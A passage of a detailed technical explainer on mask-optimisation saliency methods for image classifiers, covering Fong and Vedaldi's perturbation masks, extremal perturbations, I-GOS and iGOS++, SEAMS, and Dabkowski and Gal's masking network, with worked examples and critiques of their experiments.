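9. Repeat steps 4 to 8 until 300 updates are complete. Display 1 − m, so that the most important regions have the highest values.

One random shift per update is enough, because the shifts average out over the 300 steps. Adam divides each slope by a running estimate of its usual size, so a cell moves by about 0.1 per step even if its slope is tiny. If only the size penalty acts on a cell, the cell can go from fully removed to fully kept in about ten steps.

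The search therefore starts with too much of the image removed and restores the parts that don't need to be removed to keep the score low. Fong and Vedaldi also tried starting from random values and from masks set to 0, 0.5 or 1 throughout, and found that a circle roughly covering the object worked best. They do not explain why, but saturation is a plausible reason. When the probability of "flute" is 0.9973, deleting a cell that lowers the log-odds by 0.02 lowers the probability by only about 0.00005, which is half the size penalty for deleting it. At a probability of 0.5, deleting the same cell would lower the probability by 0.005, or 50 times the penalty. An optimiser that started from the intact image could find no single cell worth deleting, and so delete nothing.

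### Experiments with the masks

The paper's best example of a mask exposing an unexpected dependence is a picture of a jar of chocolate sauce and a spoon on a plate, where the mask marked the spoon. Fong and Vedaldi checked this by blurring a box around each object by hand. Blurring the jar lowered the probability of "chocolate sauce" from 0.610 to 0.351, and blurring the spoon lowered it to 0.015. They suggest that ImageNet's chocolate-sauce pictures contain more spoons than jars. This seemed true of the ones they looked at, but they give no count, so the cause is uncertain. The dependence on the spoon in this picture is still well supported, because a plain box cannot contain the fine structure of an adversarial mask. They made the same check on the truck whose score rose when they blurred its back bumper. Blurring a box placed according to the learned mask cut the score from 0.717 to 0.018.

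Fong and Vedaldi ran a larger test on 5,000 ImageNet pictures. They blurred each learned mask further and turned it into an on-or-off mask using a threshold that they varied from 0 to 0.95. They then replaced the marked region with a constant colour, noise or blur. With all three replacements, the class probability fell quickly as the threshold rose. This is good evidence against artefacts, because blurring and thresholding a mask destroy its fine structure, and two of the replacements were not used to learn the masks. It is weaker evidence that the masks mark the right place, because a higher threshold removes more of the picture and Fong and Vedaldi do not compare the fall with that from randomly placed masks of equal area.

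Fong and Vedaldi also compared saliency methods by how small a region had to be blurred to suppress the classifier's score. They thresholded each saliency map at several values, drew the tightest box around what remained, blurred the image inside the box and ran the classifier. For each method they then found the smallest box that suppressed the score by 80%, 90%, 95% or 99%. The learned masks gave the smallest boxes on average at all four levels. Since Fong and Vedaldi had optimised the masks for almost exactly this task, with the same classifier and the same blur, the result mainly confirms that the optimisation works.

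The masks also allowed a comparison of animal parts. The researchers had noticed that faces seemed to matter more than feet, so they took 3,558 pictures of 76 animal classes from an annotated part of ImageNet that gives the positions of eyes and feet. Around each marked point they averaged the mask over a 5 × 5 window. A lower value means that the mask removed more. In all 76 classes, the average was lower at the eyes than at the feet, but the size of the difference varied:

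| Animal group | Classes | Mask value at feet divided by value at eyes |
|---|---|---|
| Small mammals | 3 | 4.03 |
| Dogs | 8 | 3.70 |
| Medium mammals | 14 | 3.49 |
| Birds | 21 | 3.03 |
| Large mammals | 23 | 2.53 |
| Amphibians and reptiles | 7 | 1.96 |

The ratio was 3.82 for tigers but only 1.07 for bison. The result is unlikely to be due to chance, since it holds in every class. Position could account for some of it, however, because every mask starts as a circle in the centre and feet are usually near the bottom of a picture. The comparison does not separate the effect of position from that of the body part itself.

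The last experiment used adversarial examples, pictures with faint noise added to make the classifier give the wrong label. The masks for these pictures looked abnormal. Fong and Vedaldi trained AlexNet, an older image network, to tell the masks of clean pictures from those of adversarial ones, using 4,000 examples for training and 1,000 for validation. AlexNet was right 93.6% of the time, much more often than when they trained it on maps from other saliency methods. Fong and Vedaldi then applied each adversarial picture's mask to the picture to remove the region responsible for the wrong label. The classifier's original label became the top prediction again in 40.64% of 5,000 cases and was among the top five in all of them.

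The detection result shows that the masks carry information about unusual behaviour in the classifier. The evidence that the method works as a defence is much weaker. The attack was not designed to evade it, and Fong and Vedaldi give no recovery rate for blurring the whole picture, which would also remove much of the added noise.

### What the method assumes

The method needs a differentiable classifier but does not depend on the network's architecture. Fong and Vedaldi ran it on AlexNet, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet with nearly the same settings and found that the masks generally marked the same or similar parts of an image. GoogLeNet's masks looked slightly better, probably because they had tuned the settings on that network.

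The penalties also assume that the evidence lies in one or a few smooth regions, such as a dog's face. If a classifier instead recognises a beach from its overall colours, the mask may cover most of the picture or an arbitrary part of it.

Finally, the method returns one mask to represent the whole prediction. *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* (2023) argues against returning only one sufficient region. A person could identify a peacock from any of several parts, and a classifier may be able to do the same. A method that returns only one of these parts can miss an error that another would reveal. *One Explanation is Not Enough* (2020) makes a similar case with a picture of a goldfinch, for which two saliency methods highlight different regions. Instead of a single map, it proposes a graph that starts from several small regions, each sufficient for a confident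 prediction. The objection is strongest against preservation masks, because they also identify a sufficient region and show only one of the possible ones. It applies to deletion masks too whenever the classifier needs several parts together, as with the violin and the bow.

### Weights, local optima and small objects

*Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging* (2022), a review of explanation methods for brain scans, lists artefacts and the need to balance the penalties as drawbacks of the method. Fong and colleagues also came to criticise the 2017 objective for needing this balance. The score, the area and the smoothness have no common unit, so different weights give different masks and there is no clear way to compare them. They instead fix the area in advance.

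The balance varies considerably across the published settings. Fong and Vedaldi also applied masks to the internal layers of VGG-16, where grids range from 112 × 112 cells to 7 × 7, and increased the size weight from 0.00005 on the largest grid to 0.01 on the smallest. With those weights, the size penalty for removing everything is 0.63 on the largest grid and 0.49 on the smallest, compared with 0.078 for the standard mask on the input image.

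A fixed weight also treats confident and unconfident predictions differently. If the original score is 0.003, even reducing it to zero offsets the penalty for removing only 30 cells. Qi and colleagues observed that optimised masks usually work badly when the classifier's confidence is below 0.01 or its prediction is wrong. But Fong and Vedaldi report that most of their masks for 50 pictures of sunglasses still mark the glasses, although GoogLeNet classified only four of the pictures correctly and gave 17 a score below 0.01.

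Bansal and colleagues measured how much the masks change with other settings, using 1,735 ImageNet pictures. For ResNet-50, a larger blur radius made the masks sparser and noisier. For one picture of a couch, the objective rose and fell during the search instead of settling, and peaked at around step 100. The mask looked stable at steps 209 and 379 but noisy at steps 289, 309 and 319, so the standard stopping point of 300 falls in an unstable stretch. Across the dataset, changing the number of steps caused 74 times as much variation in the average insertion score as changing the random seed, and changing the blur radius caused 16.6 times as much.

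They also replaced the circular start with random starting masks, arguing that a centred circle suits ImageNet, where the main object is usually in the middle. Different seeds then gave different masks, with an average similarity of 0.72 for ResNet-50 and 0.74 for GoogLeNet, where 1 means identical. LIME scored lower in their comparable test, at 0.56 and 0.59. The published procedure always starts from the same circle for a given picture, so these figures overstate its instability, but they show how much the result depends on the starting mask.

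The instability also depends on the classifier. Bansal and colleagues repeated the tests on versions of both networks trained to resist small adversarial changes. The similarity between results from different seeds rose to about 0.95, and on the couch picture the search for the resistant ResNet-50 settled within about 10 steps. Much of the instability therefore seems to come from how irregularly an ordinary network's score responds to small changes.

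An irregular score also creates local optima, masks that no small adjustment can improve although a better mask exists elsewhere. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) reports that direct optimisation suffers significantly from them. The clearest evidence comes from Qi and colleagues, who compared the original search, which uses plain gradient descent, with their own on 28 × 28 masks for VGG-19. With identical penalty weights, the original search ended at an average objective of 0.335 and theirs at 0.224, where lower is better. Theirs was also lower at the two other pairs of weights they tried. In two of their examples, the original method marked a person in a picture of a yawl, a kind of sailing boat, and grass in a picture of an impala. A user could easily take such a mask as proof that the classifier relies on the background, when the search has only stopped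 at a local optimum. Blurring the marked region and the object separately, as with the spoon and the jar, is a quick way to check.

Fong and Vedaldi found that very small objects often produced no clear mask, and attributed this to the size and smoothness penalties. The coarse grid probably contributes. If the optimiser completely removes a single cell, later smoothing leaves only about a third of that deletion at the cell's centre. Reaching 97% takes a block of 3 × 3 cells, or 24 × 24 pixels, which covers much more than a small object. Even so, the method did surprisingly well on some very small traffic lights. Larger objects can fail too. The masks for a vestment and a passenger car covered only a small part of each. Numerical instability spoiled several networks' masks for a holster that even a person would struggle to make out.

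## Masks of fixed area and later optimisers

In 2019 Fong and colleagues replaced the weighted sum in the 2017 objective with a procedure that fixes the mask's area in advance and optimises only the score. They call the result an extremal perturbation, meaning the edit with the largest effect among all smooth edits of the same area.

### Why the weights have no clear meaning

A penalty weight sets how much the score must rise to justify keeping more area, and nothing about the classifier determines the right value. Suppose the best masks keeping 5%, 10%, 20% and 40% of a picture have scores of 0.70, 0.85, 0.92 and 0.95. The table gives each mask's score minus the weight times its area.

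| Area kept | Score | Weight 0.5 | Weight 2 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.70 | 0.675 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| 20% | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.12 |
| 40% | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.15 | −0.65 |

A weight of 0.5 selects the 20% mask, a weight of 2 the 10% mask and a weight of 4 the 5% mask. All three are correct solutions for the same picture and classifier.

Some masks are not optimal at any weight on area. Suppose a classifier needs both the violin and the bow, and the best masks of 5%, 10% and 20% score 0.25, 0.30 and 0.95. The 10% mask beats the smaller one only if the weight is below 1, and the larger one only if it is above 6.5. No weight meets both conditions, so a user could not find out what the classifier does with 10% of the picture by adjusting the weight.

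### Extremal perturbations step by step

Fong and colleagues write the problem as two nested searches. For a given area a, m_a is the mask that maximises f_c(E(m)) among smooth masks covering that share of the picture. The final answer is the mask with the smallest area a* whose score reaches a target f₀. In their main experiments, the procedure on VGG-16 runs as follows:

1. Choose an area, beginning with 5% of the picture.
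2. Start from a coarse mask that keeps everything, then enlarge and smooth it to the size of the picture.
3. Blur each pixel according to its mask value, run the classifier and read off the raw score for the correct class, before the network converts its scores into probabilities.
4. Subtract a heavy penalty for departing from the chosen area, and update the mask by gradient ascent.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, without restarting the mask, for 1,600 updates.
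6. Do the same for areas of 10%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%.
7. Return the smallest mask whose score is at least that of the intact picture.

The full sweep takes 9,600 updates, compared with 300 for the 2017 mask. This version uses the preservation objective, but Fong and colleagues also describe a deletion version and a hybrid. The hybrid maximises the score of the region alone minus the score of the picture without that region.

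They say that their design removes every tunable setting from the optimisation problem. Cooper and colleagues object that a user still has to choose the learning rate, the number of steps, the degree of blur and several other settings, which may not suit a new classifier or dataset. The search does require these choices, but the user no longer has to weigh score against area, and the remaining choice in the problem itself, the target score, is easy to interpret.

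### The area penalty

Fong and colleagues sort the mask values from lowest to highest and compare them with the sorted values of a perfect mask of the right area, which are zeros followed by ones. The penalty is the sum of the squared differences. It responds smoothly to small changes in the mask, as gradient ascent requires. Counting the values close to 1 would need an extra setting to define "close".

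For example, take a mask with the five values (0.1, 0.9, 0.4, 0.8, 0.0) and a target area of 40%. Sorting gives (0.0, 0.1, 0.4, 0.8, 0.9). A perfect mask would keep two cells out of five, so its sorted values are (0, 0, 0, 1, 1). The penalty is

0² + 0.1² + 0.4² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.22.

Most of the penalty comes from the 0.4. The penalty pushes that value towards 0 and pushes the 0.8 and the 0.9 towards 1. A constraint on the average alone would allow five values of 0.4, which also average 40% but have a sorting penalty of 1.20. The method therefore produces masks that are nearly all zeros and ones.

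The penalty has a weight, but Fong and colleagues avoid having to tune it by making it very large, starting at 300 and doubling it after one third and two thirds of the updates. Once the mask meets the area constraint almost exactly, increasing the weight further hardly changes which mask is best. The sorted mask values contain no information about position, so the classifier's score determines which pixels to keep.

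### Smoothing by max-convolution

The masks also have to be smooth to avoid adversarial artefacts. Ordinary smoothing replaces each value with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours. This conflicts with the area penalty because it reduces an isolated 1. With weights of ¼, ½ and ¼, the row (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) becomes (0, ¼, ½, ¼, 0).

Max-convolution takes the largest weighted neighbour instead of the average:

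m(u) = the maximum over all v of k(u − v) · m̄(v),

where m̄ is the unsmoothed mask and k is a kernel that equals 1 at its centre and falls off with distance. With kernel values of ½, 1 and ½, the same row becomes (0, ½, 1, ½, 0), so the 1 survives. Fong and colleagues prove that smoothing never lowers a value and that the smoothed mask never changes more steeply than the kernel. The smoothness is therefore guaranteed and needs no penalty weight.

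A strict maximum passes a gradient back to only one cell, which slows learning. The method instead uses a weighted average that weights each candidate value z in proportion to exp(z/T), with 1/T about 20. For candidates of 1.0 and 0.9, the result is about 0.99, and both cells receive a gradient.

### What the area curves show

Running the procedure with several mask areas shows which evidence the optimiser selects first. At 5% of the picture, the masks keep the fretboard of a banjo or the tusk of an elephant. At 20%, they tend to cover more of the object.

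In the porcupine picture mentioned earlier, keeping only about 15% of the image gives a higher score than the whole image. Blurring the marked region instead lowers the score to roughly that of a fully blurred picture once the region reaches about 20%. A region of this size is thus close to both sufficient and necessary for a high score. The high score at 15% is weaker evidence that the rest of the picture counts against "porcupine", because the optimiser searched a vast number of masks for one that scored highly.

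Fong and colleagues also checked whether larger masks always score at least as high as smaller ones, up to the area a*. This held for 98.45% of ImageNet validation pictures, and they conclude that the network usually accumulates evidence steadily. The figure probably overstates how common this is. If the test used the standard list of areas, a picture with an a* of 5% or 10% had at most one smaller area, so it passed automatically because there was nothing to compare.

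Cooper and colleagues also object that a nearly binary mask hides differences in importance within the marked region. A single mask covering 20% of the image gives the dog's nose and ear the same value. Fong and colleagues add up the masks for four areas for the pointing game, because a binary mask has no highest point. The sum partly recovers the differences, since a pixel that appears in all four masks ranks above one that appears only in the largest.

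This ranking makes sense only if each mask contains the smaller ones, which the method doesn't require. Byra and Skibbe (2025) point out in *Generating visual explanations from deep networks using implicit neural representations* that the search starts from scratch for every area and can select a different region each time. When it does, the sum mixes several explanations.

### Whether a smaller mask would do

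Fong and colleagues argue that if a* is the smallest area that reaches the target score, no smaller mask reaches it, so a single mask describes a whole family of edits. This holds for the exact solution among the smooth masks they consider, but the algorithm may not find that solution because it tries only six areas and runs a gradient search at each.

The gaps between tested areas are easy to fill. If the 10% mask fails and the 20% mask succeeds, trying areas in between would show whether the search can find a smaller mask that succeeds, perhaps at 12%. Local optima are harder to rule out, and the area penalty may create some. Swapping a kept pixel with a removed one changes their mask values from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The penalty is zero at both ends but 0.5 at the midpoint, (0.5, 0.5). If the penalty has a large weight, the optimiser may keep a poor early choice because the penalty rises too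 much along every gradual path to a better one.

*From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), by the research group behind I-GOS, provides good evidence that gradient searches miss small sufficient regions. The researchers divided 5,000 ImageNet pictures into 7 × 7 patches and looked for regions that preserve at least 90% of the classifier's confidence. They used a beam search, which keeps a shortlist of promising combinations of patches at each step. For about 80% of the pictures, they found a region covering no more than 20% of the image. I-GOS and Grad-CAM, which derives a coarse map from one of the network's later layers, did significantly worse.

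They did not test extremal perturbations, so the result applies to that method only by analogy. Beam search is not exhaustive either, since there are about 2 billion ways to choose 9 of 49 patches. But finding one smaller region that reaches the target is enough to refute a claim of minimality, although failed searches cannot prove such a claim. A reader can safely conclude from an extremal mask that its region is sufficient under the chosen blur, which a single run of the classifier confirms, and that its area is an upper limit on the smallest sufficient area.

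Even a true minimum may not be the only explanation. About 30% of the pictures in the beam search had more than one sufficient region. The researchers counted two regions as different if they shared at most one patch.

Fong (2020), in *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks*, prefers extremal perturbations to XRAI, which also produces regions of fixed area. XRAI adds the best available superpixel at each step until it has used up the area. Fong argues that extremal perturbations search a wide range of free-form masks, while a greedy choice at each step usually misses the best overall result. Fong is right about greedy choices, but the gradient ascent used for extremal perturbations doesn't guarantee the best result either.

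### Masks over internal channels

The sorting penalty doesn't depend on the layout of a picture, so it also works on a plain list of features. Fong and colleagues applied it to the channels of GoogLeNet. A channel is the output of one filter at every position, and the layer they chose has 528 of them, each a 14 × 14 grid. The mask multiplies each channel's whole grid by a single value. It needs no smoothing, because neighbouring channels have no special relationship.

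They ran 300 updates for each of 21 mask sizes, from one channel to all 528, and selected the smallest set that restored the original class score. In one example, 25 channels were enough, less than 5% of the layer's total. The other 503 may still help distinguish the class from similar ones.

Because a list of 25 channel numbers means little to a person, Fong and colleagues add up the masked activations to make a heat map, and use feature inversion to generate a picture that strongly activates the same channels. They also average the masks over all validation pictures of a class to find the channel most important to that class. The pictures generated for these channels looked highly specific to the class, but this is a visual judgement on a few examples.

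The experiment covers one layer and replaces each removed channel with zero. Fong lists both as limitations and suggests trying other replacement values. Setting 503 channels to zero may take the later layers as far from their usual inputs as a mostly grey photograph takes the whole network, although zero is a natural value for a switched-off channel.

### Optimisers guided by integrated gradients

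I-GOS, by Qi and colleagues, keeps the weighted penalties of the 2017 objective but changes the direction of each step to try to avoid local optima. They argue that the class score is already known to be low for the fully blurred picture. The size and smoothness penalties rule that picture out as an answer, but the optimiser can use it as a rough guide to which way to move.

At each step, I-GOS computes the slope of the class score at 20 points on a straight line between the current mask and a mask of zeros, then averages the slopes to get an integrated gradient. In the earlier photograph of two dogs, the score is the smaller of 1 and the total evidence, m₁ + m₂, so the ordinary slope is zero when both mask values are 1. On the half of the line nearer to zero, the total is below 1 and the score responds to both dogs. Averaged over the whole line, the slope is about 1/8 for each dog, so the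 optimiser starts to remove them together.

I-GOS uses ordinary gradients for the penalties. It starts each update with a large step and shortens it until the objective falls by enough. The optimisation usually takes 10 to 20 steps, with an average of 13. Each step needs 20 gradients, so the average total is about 260, close to the 300 needed for the original mask.

I-GOS also adds fresh random noise to the picture at every point on the line, so that the mask can't rely on exact pixel values. On 224 × 224 masks, leaving out the noise lowered the insertion score from 0.525 to 0.419. In a picture of a daddy longlegs, the mask covered the whole legs when noise was used, but only cut across each leg when it was left out. Cutting across the legs may already be enough to lower the classifier's score.

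Qi and colleagues have no proof that the procedure converges, and they report that it still sometimes stops at a local optimum. They prove that for a quadratic function whose minimum is at the baseline, the integrated gradient is a scaled-down ordinary gradient. Any advantage must therefore come from the irregular shape of the functions that real networks compute, and the evidence for an advantage is experimental.

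The successor method, iGOS++, also maximises the score when only the marked region is visible, much like the hybrid objective of Fong and colleagues. This is meant to stop masks from breaking a feature without covering it. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* reports that the change raised the insertion score from 59% to 72% at resolutions of 28 × 28 and 224 × 224.

iGOS++ also changes the smoothness penalty. It multiplies each difference between neighbouring mask values by exp(−d²/σ²), where d is the difference in colour between the two pixels. Where the colours match, the full penalty applies. Where they differ by 2σ, less than 2% of it remains. The mask's edges therefore tend to follow the edges of objects, which keeps fine masks from scattering. The drawback is that a neat outline may then come from the photograph and not from the classifier.

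The researchers used iGOS++ on a network they had trained on more than 10,000 chest X-rays to detect COVID-19. Some masks marked printed characters in the corner of the image. Grad-CAM was too coarse to reveal this problem and pointed only to the chest area. When the researchers left a character sharp and blurred the chest, the network still predicted COVID-19 for some patients. Removing the characters from the data significantly improved performance on new images. These results are stronger evidence than a plausible-looking map because the researchers tested the suspected cause and then corrected it.

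### Recent masks for single images

Byra and Skibbe keep the sorting penalty but represent all the masks for one image with a small neural network, which takes a pixel's coordinates and a target area and outputs the mask value. They train it for 4,000 rounds on areas drawn at random between 2.5% and 20%. Because one network produces every mask, a small change in area usually changes the region only slightly. Unlike Dabkowski and Gal's masking network, it does not take the image as input and must be retrained for each one.

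Starting the network from different random weights sometimes gave plausible masks that did not overlap. Byra and Skibbe therefore added a penalty for overlap with earlier masks, so that repeated training yields several separate explanations. They found that a classifier may associate a label with both the object and its usual surroundings.

The starting mask also matters in medical images. *SSplain* (2025) explains predictions of retinopathy of prematurity, an eye disease of premature babies, with masks that have to be sparse and smooth. The optimiser ran for 50 iterations when the starting mask was based on the image's brightness. With a uniform starting mask, it ran for 400 iterations and still gave less sparse and less smooth results. A brightness-based start may suit these images, but it makes it harder to tell whether a bright structure is marked because it matters to the classifier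 or because it was in the starting mask.

The choice of what replaces masked pixels is also a problem for vision transformers. For a ResNet-101, *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) uses black, white and average-colour backgrounds, because ResNets seem to treat plain images as uninformative. The transformer in the same work often seemed to associate plain backgrounds with particular classes, so the researchers used blur instead. As described earlier, however, Jain and colleagues found that blacked-out patches easily misled the ResNet-50 they tested, so a colour that is neutral when it fills the whole image may not be neutral next to fragments of a photograph.

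*What Pixels Are Enough?* presents SEAMS, a method for both transformers and recent convolutional networks. It fits a mask over 2,000 iterations to preserve any chosen output, such as a class probability or the list of numbers a transformer uses to summarise the whole image. SEAMS controls the mask's area without sorting, by dividing positive activations by their average and multiplying them by a budget, α, which it learns along with the mask. With a budget of 0.25, activations of 1, 1, 2 and 12 become 0.06, 0.06, 0.13 and 0.75. Raising the last activation to 48 gives 0.02, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.92, because the total is fixed and increasing one value lowers the others. SEAMS then clips the values at 1, which leaves most masks nearly binary.

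The removed area is filled with a mixture of a blurred copy of the picture and a heavily distorted copy that has warped shapes and altered colours. At a budget of 0.25, a fully removed pixel is 75% blurred copy and 25% distorted copy. The distortion is meant to stop the mask from relying on colours and textures that survive blurring.

SEAMS brings back the trade-off that Fong and colleagues wanted to avoid, because its objective is the squared error in the preserved output plus 2α. The squared error of a single probability can't exceed 1, but the error of a long list of numbers has no such limit, so the same weight of 2 can matter more for one output than for another. The paper finds that different outputs yield different masks for the same picture, and some of the difference may come from this change of scale. It also reports that different networks often need different regions even when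 their outputs are preserved about equally well.

*Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?* (2025) adapts iGOS++ to models that answer questions about a picture in free text. A classifier gives a score for each class, but an open-ended answer has no ready-made score to raise or lower, so the researchers had to generalise the objective. They also fit one heat map to deletion and insertion together, which they say makes the optimisation simpler and more stable. The map covers only the picture, so it cannot show how much of an answer the model drew from the wording of the question.

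## Training a network to predict masks

Dabkowski and Gal's masking network produces a mask in a single forward pass instead of running a separate search for each picture. Their objective requires the same mask to satisfy both preservation and deletion, unlike the one Fong and Vedaldi developed in parallel.

### Sufficient and destroying regions

Dabkowski and Gal define the smallest sufficient region as the smallest part of the picture that alone allows a confident classification, and the smallest destroying region as the smallest part whose removal prevents a confident classification. Their example is a picture of several seals, in which they found both regions with Fong and Vedaldi's optimiser. The sufficient region is very small and shows only one seal, including part of its face and whiskers. The classifier is still more than 90% confident of "seal", although a person would find the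 animal hard to recognise. The destroying region is much larger because it has to cover the evidence for every seal.

Either region can be incomplete. The sufficient region doesn't show that the other seals also support the prediction, and in the earlier violinist example, a destroying region may leave out the bow. Dabkowski and Gal therefore look for one region that gives a high score when kept alone and a low score when removed. In these examples, it would have to cover all the seals, or both the violin and the bow.

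*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) works out how large a combined region has to be. In the paper, a set of features is sufficient if keeping only that set leaves the prediction within ε of the original. A set is necessary if removing it brings the prediction within ε of the baseline, which is the average prediction when every feature is replaced. The result assumes that a sufficient set stays sufficient and a necessary set stays necessary when features are added, and that ε is less than half the gap between the original prediction and the baseline.

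Under these assumptions, a sufficient set and a necessary set always overlap. If they did not, removing the necessary set would leave the sufficient set intact, and the prediction would have to be close to both the original and the baseline. The union of the two sets is both sufficient and necessary, and because they overlap, it is smaller than the sum of their sizes. If the sufficient set covers 10% of a picture and the necessary set 25%, their union covers less than 35%. Real classifiers can break the first assumption, since adding part of a picture sometimes lowers the score, as the truck's bumper did.

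Phang, Park and Geras (2020), in *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability*, tested combining the preservation and deletion objectives by training masking networks for a fixed ResNet-50. With either objective alone, the localisation error on held-out pictures was between 39.7% and 41.2%. With both, it was 35.7% or 38.0%, depending on how they scored the picture with the region removed. This only moderately supports the combined objective, because a region that covers more of the object matches a hand-drawn box better whether or not the classifier uses the whole region.

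### The objective

As before, E(M) is the picture with only the marked region kept, so E(1 − M) is the picture with that region removed. Dabkowski and Gal minimise

λ₁ · TV(M) + λ₂ · AV(M) − log f_c(E(M)) + λ₃ · f_c(E(1 − M))^λ₄,

with λ₁ = 10, λ₂ = 10⁻³, λ₃ = 5 and λ₄ = 0.3.

TV(M) is the total-variation penalty, here with squared instead of cubed differences, and AV(M) is the average mask value, which penalises large regions.

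The logarithm is the preservation term. Its penalty is close to zero when the kept region gives the class a probability near 1, and rises without limit as the probability approaches zero. The penalty is 0.05 at a probability of 0.95, 0.69 at 0.5 and 6.91 at 0.001.

The last term penalises any probability that remains after the region is deleted. Its exponent of 0.3 keeps the penalty substantial even when that probability is small. A remaining probability of 0.05 adds 5 × 0.05^0.3, or about 2.0, to the loss, and one of 0.001 still adds about 0.6. With an exponent of 1, these penalties would be 0.25 and 0.005, so removing the last traces of evidence would barely reduce the loss.

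The table applies the preservation and deletion terms to the photograph of two dogs. It assumes the classifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.95 if at least one dog is visible and 0.001 if neither is. The last row is an adversarial artefact like the one described earlier. It changes half the pixels by 2% and destroys the prediction without hiding either dog.

| Region marked by the mask | Preservation cost | Deletion cost | Total |
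|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.91 | 4.92 | 11.83 |
| One dog | 0.05 | 4.92 | 4.97 |
| Both dogs | 0.05 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| The whole picture | 0.05 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| A faint pattern (2% at half the pixels) | 6.91 | 0.63 | 7.54 |

The artefact does well on deletion but badly on preservation, because the preserved picture contains at most 2% of the photograph, mixed into the replacement. Requiring one mask to do both jobs therefore guards against faint patterns. However, a mask covering the whole picture scores exactly the same on both as one covering only the two dogs, so only the area penalty distinguishes them.

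The printed weights cannot do this with the printed formulas. Since AV(M) is an average, a weight of 10⁻³ means that marking the whole picture adds only 0.001 to the loss for area. A sharp-edged square 100 pixels wide would add 4,000 for smoothness, far more than it could take off the other terms, so the best mask would be the whole picture. If the two weights were exchanged, the square would add 0.4 for smoothness and about 2.0 for area, while the whole picture would add 10 for area. Dabkowski and Gal may have listed the weights in the wrong order, or their software may scale the terms differently. Anyone reimplementing the method from the paper should check this first.

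### The masking network

The network has a U-Net design, which researchers first developed to outline structures in biomedical images. A U-Net compresses a picture into a coarse grid of features, then enlarges the grid again and adds back finer detail from the earlier layers. For a 224 × 224 picture and a requested class, Dabkowski and Gal's version works as follows:

1. A ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet processes the picture. This encoder produces features at five scales, each half the width and height of the one before. The coarsest is a grid of 7 × 7 positions.
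2. A filter weakens the features at positions that do not match the requested class.
3. An upsampling block doubles the width and height of the grid, attaches the encoder's features for that resolution and processes them together in three groups of convolutional layers. Three such blocks enlarge the grid from 7 × 7 to 56 × 56. The first has 768 output channels, and each later block has half as many as the one before.
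4. A final layer reduces the result to two numbers, C₀ and C₁, at each position. The mask value is |C₀| / (|C₀| + |C₁|).
5. Bilinear interpolation, which fills in values between neighbouring cells, enlarges the mask by a factor of four to the size of the picture.

The filter stores a list of numbers, C_s, for every class s. At each position, it multiplies the encoder's features X by σ(X · C_s), where σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. For example, if there are only two features and the list for "dog" is (1, −0.5), a position with features (2, 1) has a dot product of 1.5, so its features are scaled to 82% of their original values. A position with features (0.5, 3) has a dot product of −1, so its features are scaled to 27%. The filter roughly locates the class, and the upsampling blocks refine the outline.

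The network learns the class lists along with its other weights. In the paper's plots, lists for related classes lie close together, with fungi in one cluster and geographical formations in another.

The output ratio is unusual because it depends only on the relative magnitudes of the two channels' values. Values of 3 and −1 give 0.75, and so do 30 and −10. Dabkowski and Gal first tried the sigmoid and the similar tanh function, but training did not work properly with either. They say that the extra freedom of two channels helped greatly. One possible reason is that the ratio can reach exactly 0 or 1, while a sigmoid only approaches those values as its input grows in magnitude without limit.

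### Training with false labels and random replacements

Dabkowski and Gal train masking networks for AlexNet, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 on 250,000 ImageNet pictures each, keeping the encoder's weights fixed as well as the classifier's. One training step consists of the following:

1. Take a picture and choose a class. In 70% of cases this is the picture's correct label, and in 30% it is a false one.
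2. Run the masking network to get a mask for that class.
3. If the label is false, apply only the area penalty.
4. If the label is correct, draw a replacement picture. Half the time it is a blurred copy of the original (σ = 10 pixels), and otherwise it is a random colour with Gaussian noise.
5. Run the classifier on the picture with only the marked region kept, and again on the picture with that region removed. Compute all four terms of the objective.
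6. Use backpropagation through the classifier to find how the mask should change, then through the masking network to update its weights.

An earlier version of the network, trained only with correct labels, learned to ignore the requested class and always mark the most prominent object. This worked because the correct label nearly always described that object. When the label is false, the network can lower the loss only by making the mask blank, so the mask has to depend on whether the requested class is present. Dabkowski and Gal also speed up training by raising the filter's highest value for correct labels and lowering it for false ones.

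The paper's examples suggest that the network uses the class name. Given "desk", its mask leaves out a cat in the same picture. Given "Irish setter" or "street sign", it returns no mask for pictures that contain neither.

A random replacement is harder to exploit because the network has to produce its mask before it knows which replacement will be used. Suppose a mask that relies on an artefact leaves a probability of 0.01 under blur but 0.9 under noise. Its average deletion loss is 3.05, compared with 2.04 for a mask that leaves 0.05 under both. Dabkowski and Gal say that random replacement greatly improved the masks, but they give no measurements without it.

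### Whether a shared network resists artefacts

Dabkowski and Gal argue that optimising a mask for one picture makes it overfit, capturing quirks of that picture rather than the classifier's general behaviour. Preventing artefacts then takes a strong smoothness penalty, which blurs the mask. They accept that a masking network could also learn to produce artefacts, but say this is difficult in practice because the network acts as a kind of "regulariser", making some patterns more likely than others. In an earlier draft, they instead gave the reason that the network would need to learn adversarial patterns for every class to do well on preservation.

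Both reasons are plausible, but sharing a network is not enough. In *Classifier-agnostic saliency map extraction*, Żołna, Geras and Cho (2018) trained a masking network against a single fixed ResNet-50 as a baseline, and it learned adversarial masks. They tested the masks on 37 classifiers. Most failed when the marked region was removed, but accuracy rose dramatically after a simple algorithm filled the gaps from nearby pixels. The masks had therefore not really covered the objects, since filling the gaps this way could not otherwise have restored so much evidence.

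The baseline had no preservation term, smoothness penalty or random replacement, so its failure does not show that Dabkowski and Gal's full method would also fail. But it suggests that much of the full method's protection comes from these additions.

Avoiding overfitting can also make a masking network worse at explaining a single prediction, because the network learns which regions usually matter for a class. Suppose a classifier relies on the jar in most pictures of chocolate sauce but on the spoon in one of them. The network may still highlight the jar in that picture, while a mask optimised for that picture is more likely to highlight the spoon.

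### What the method requires

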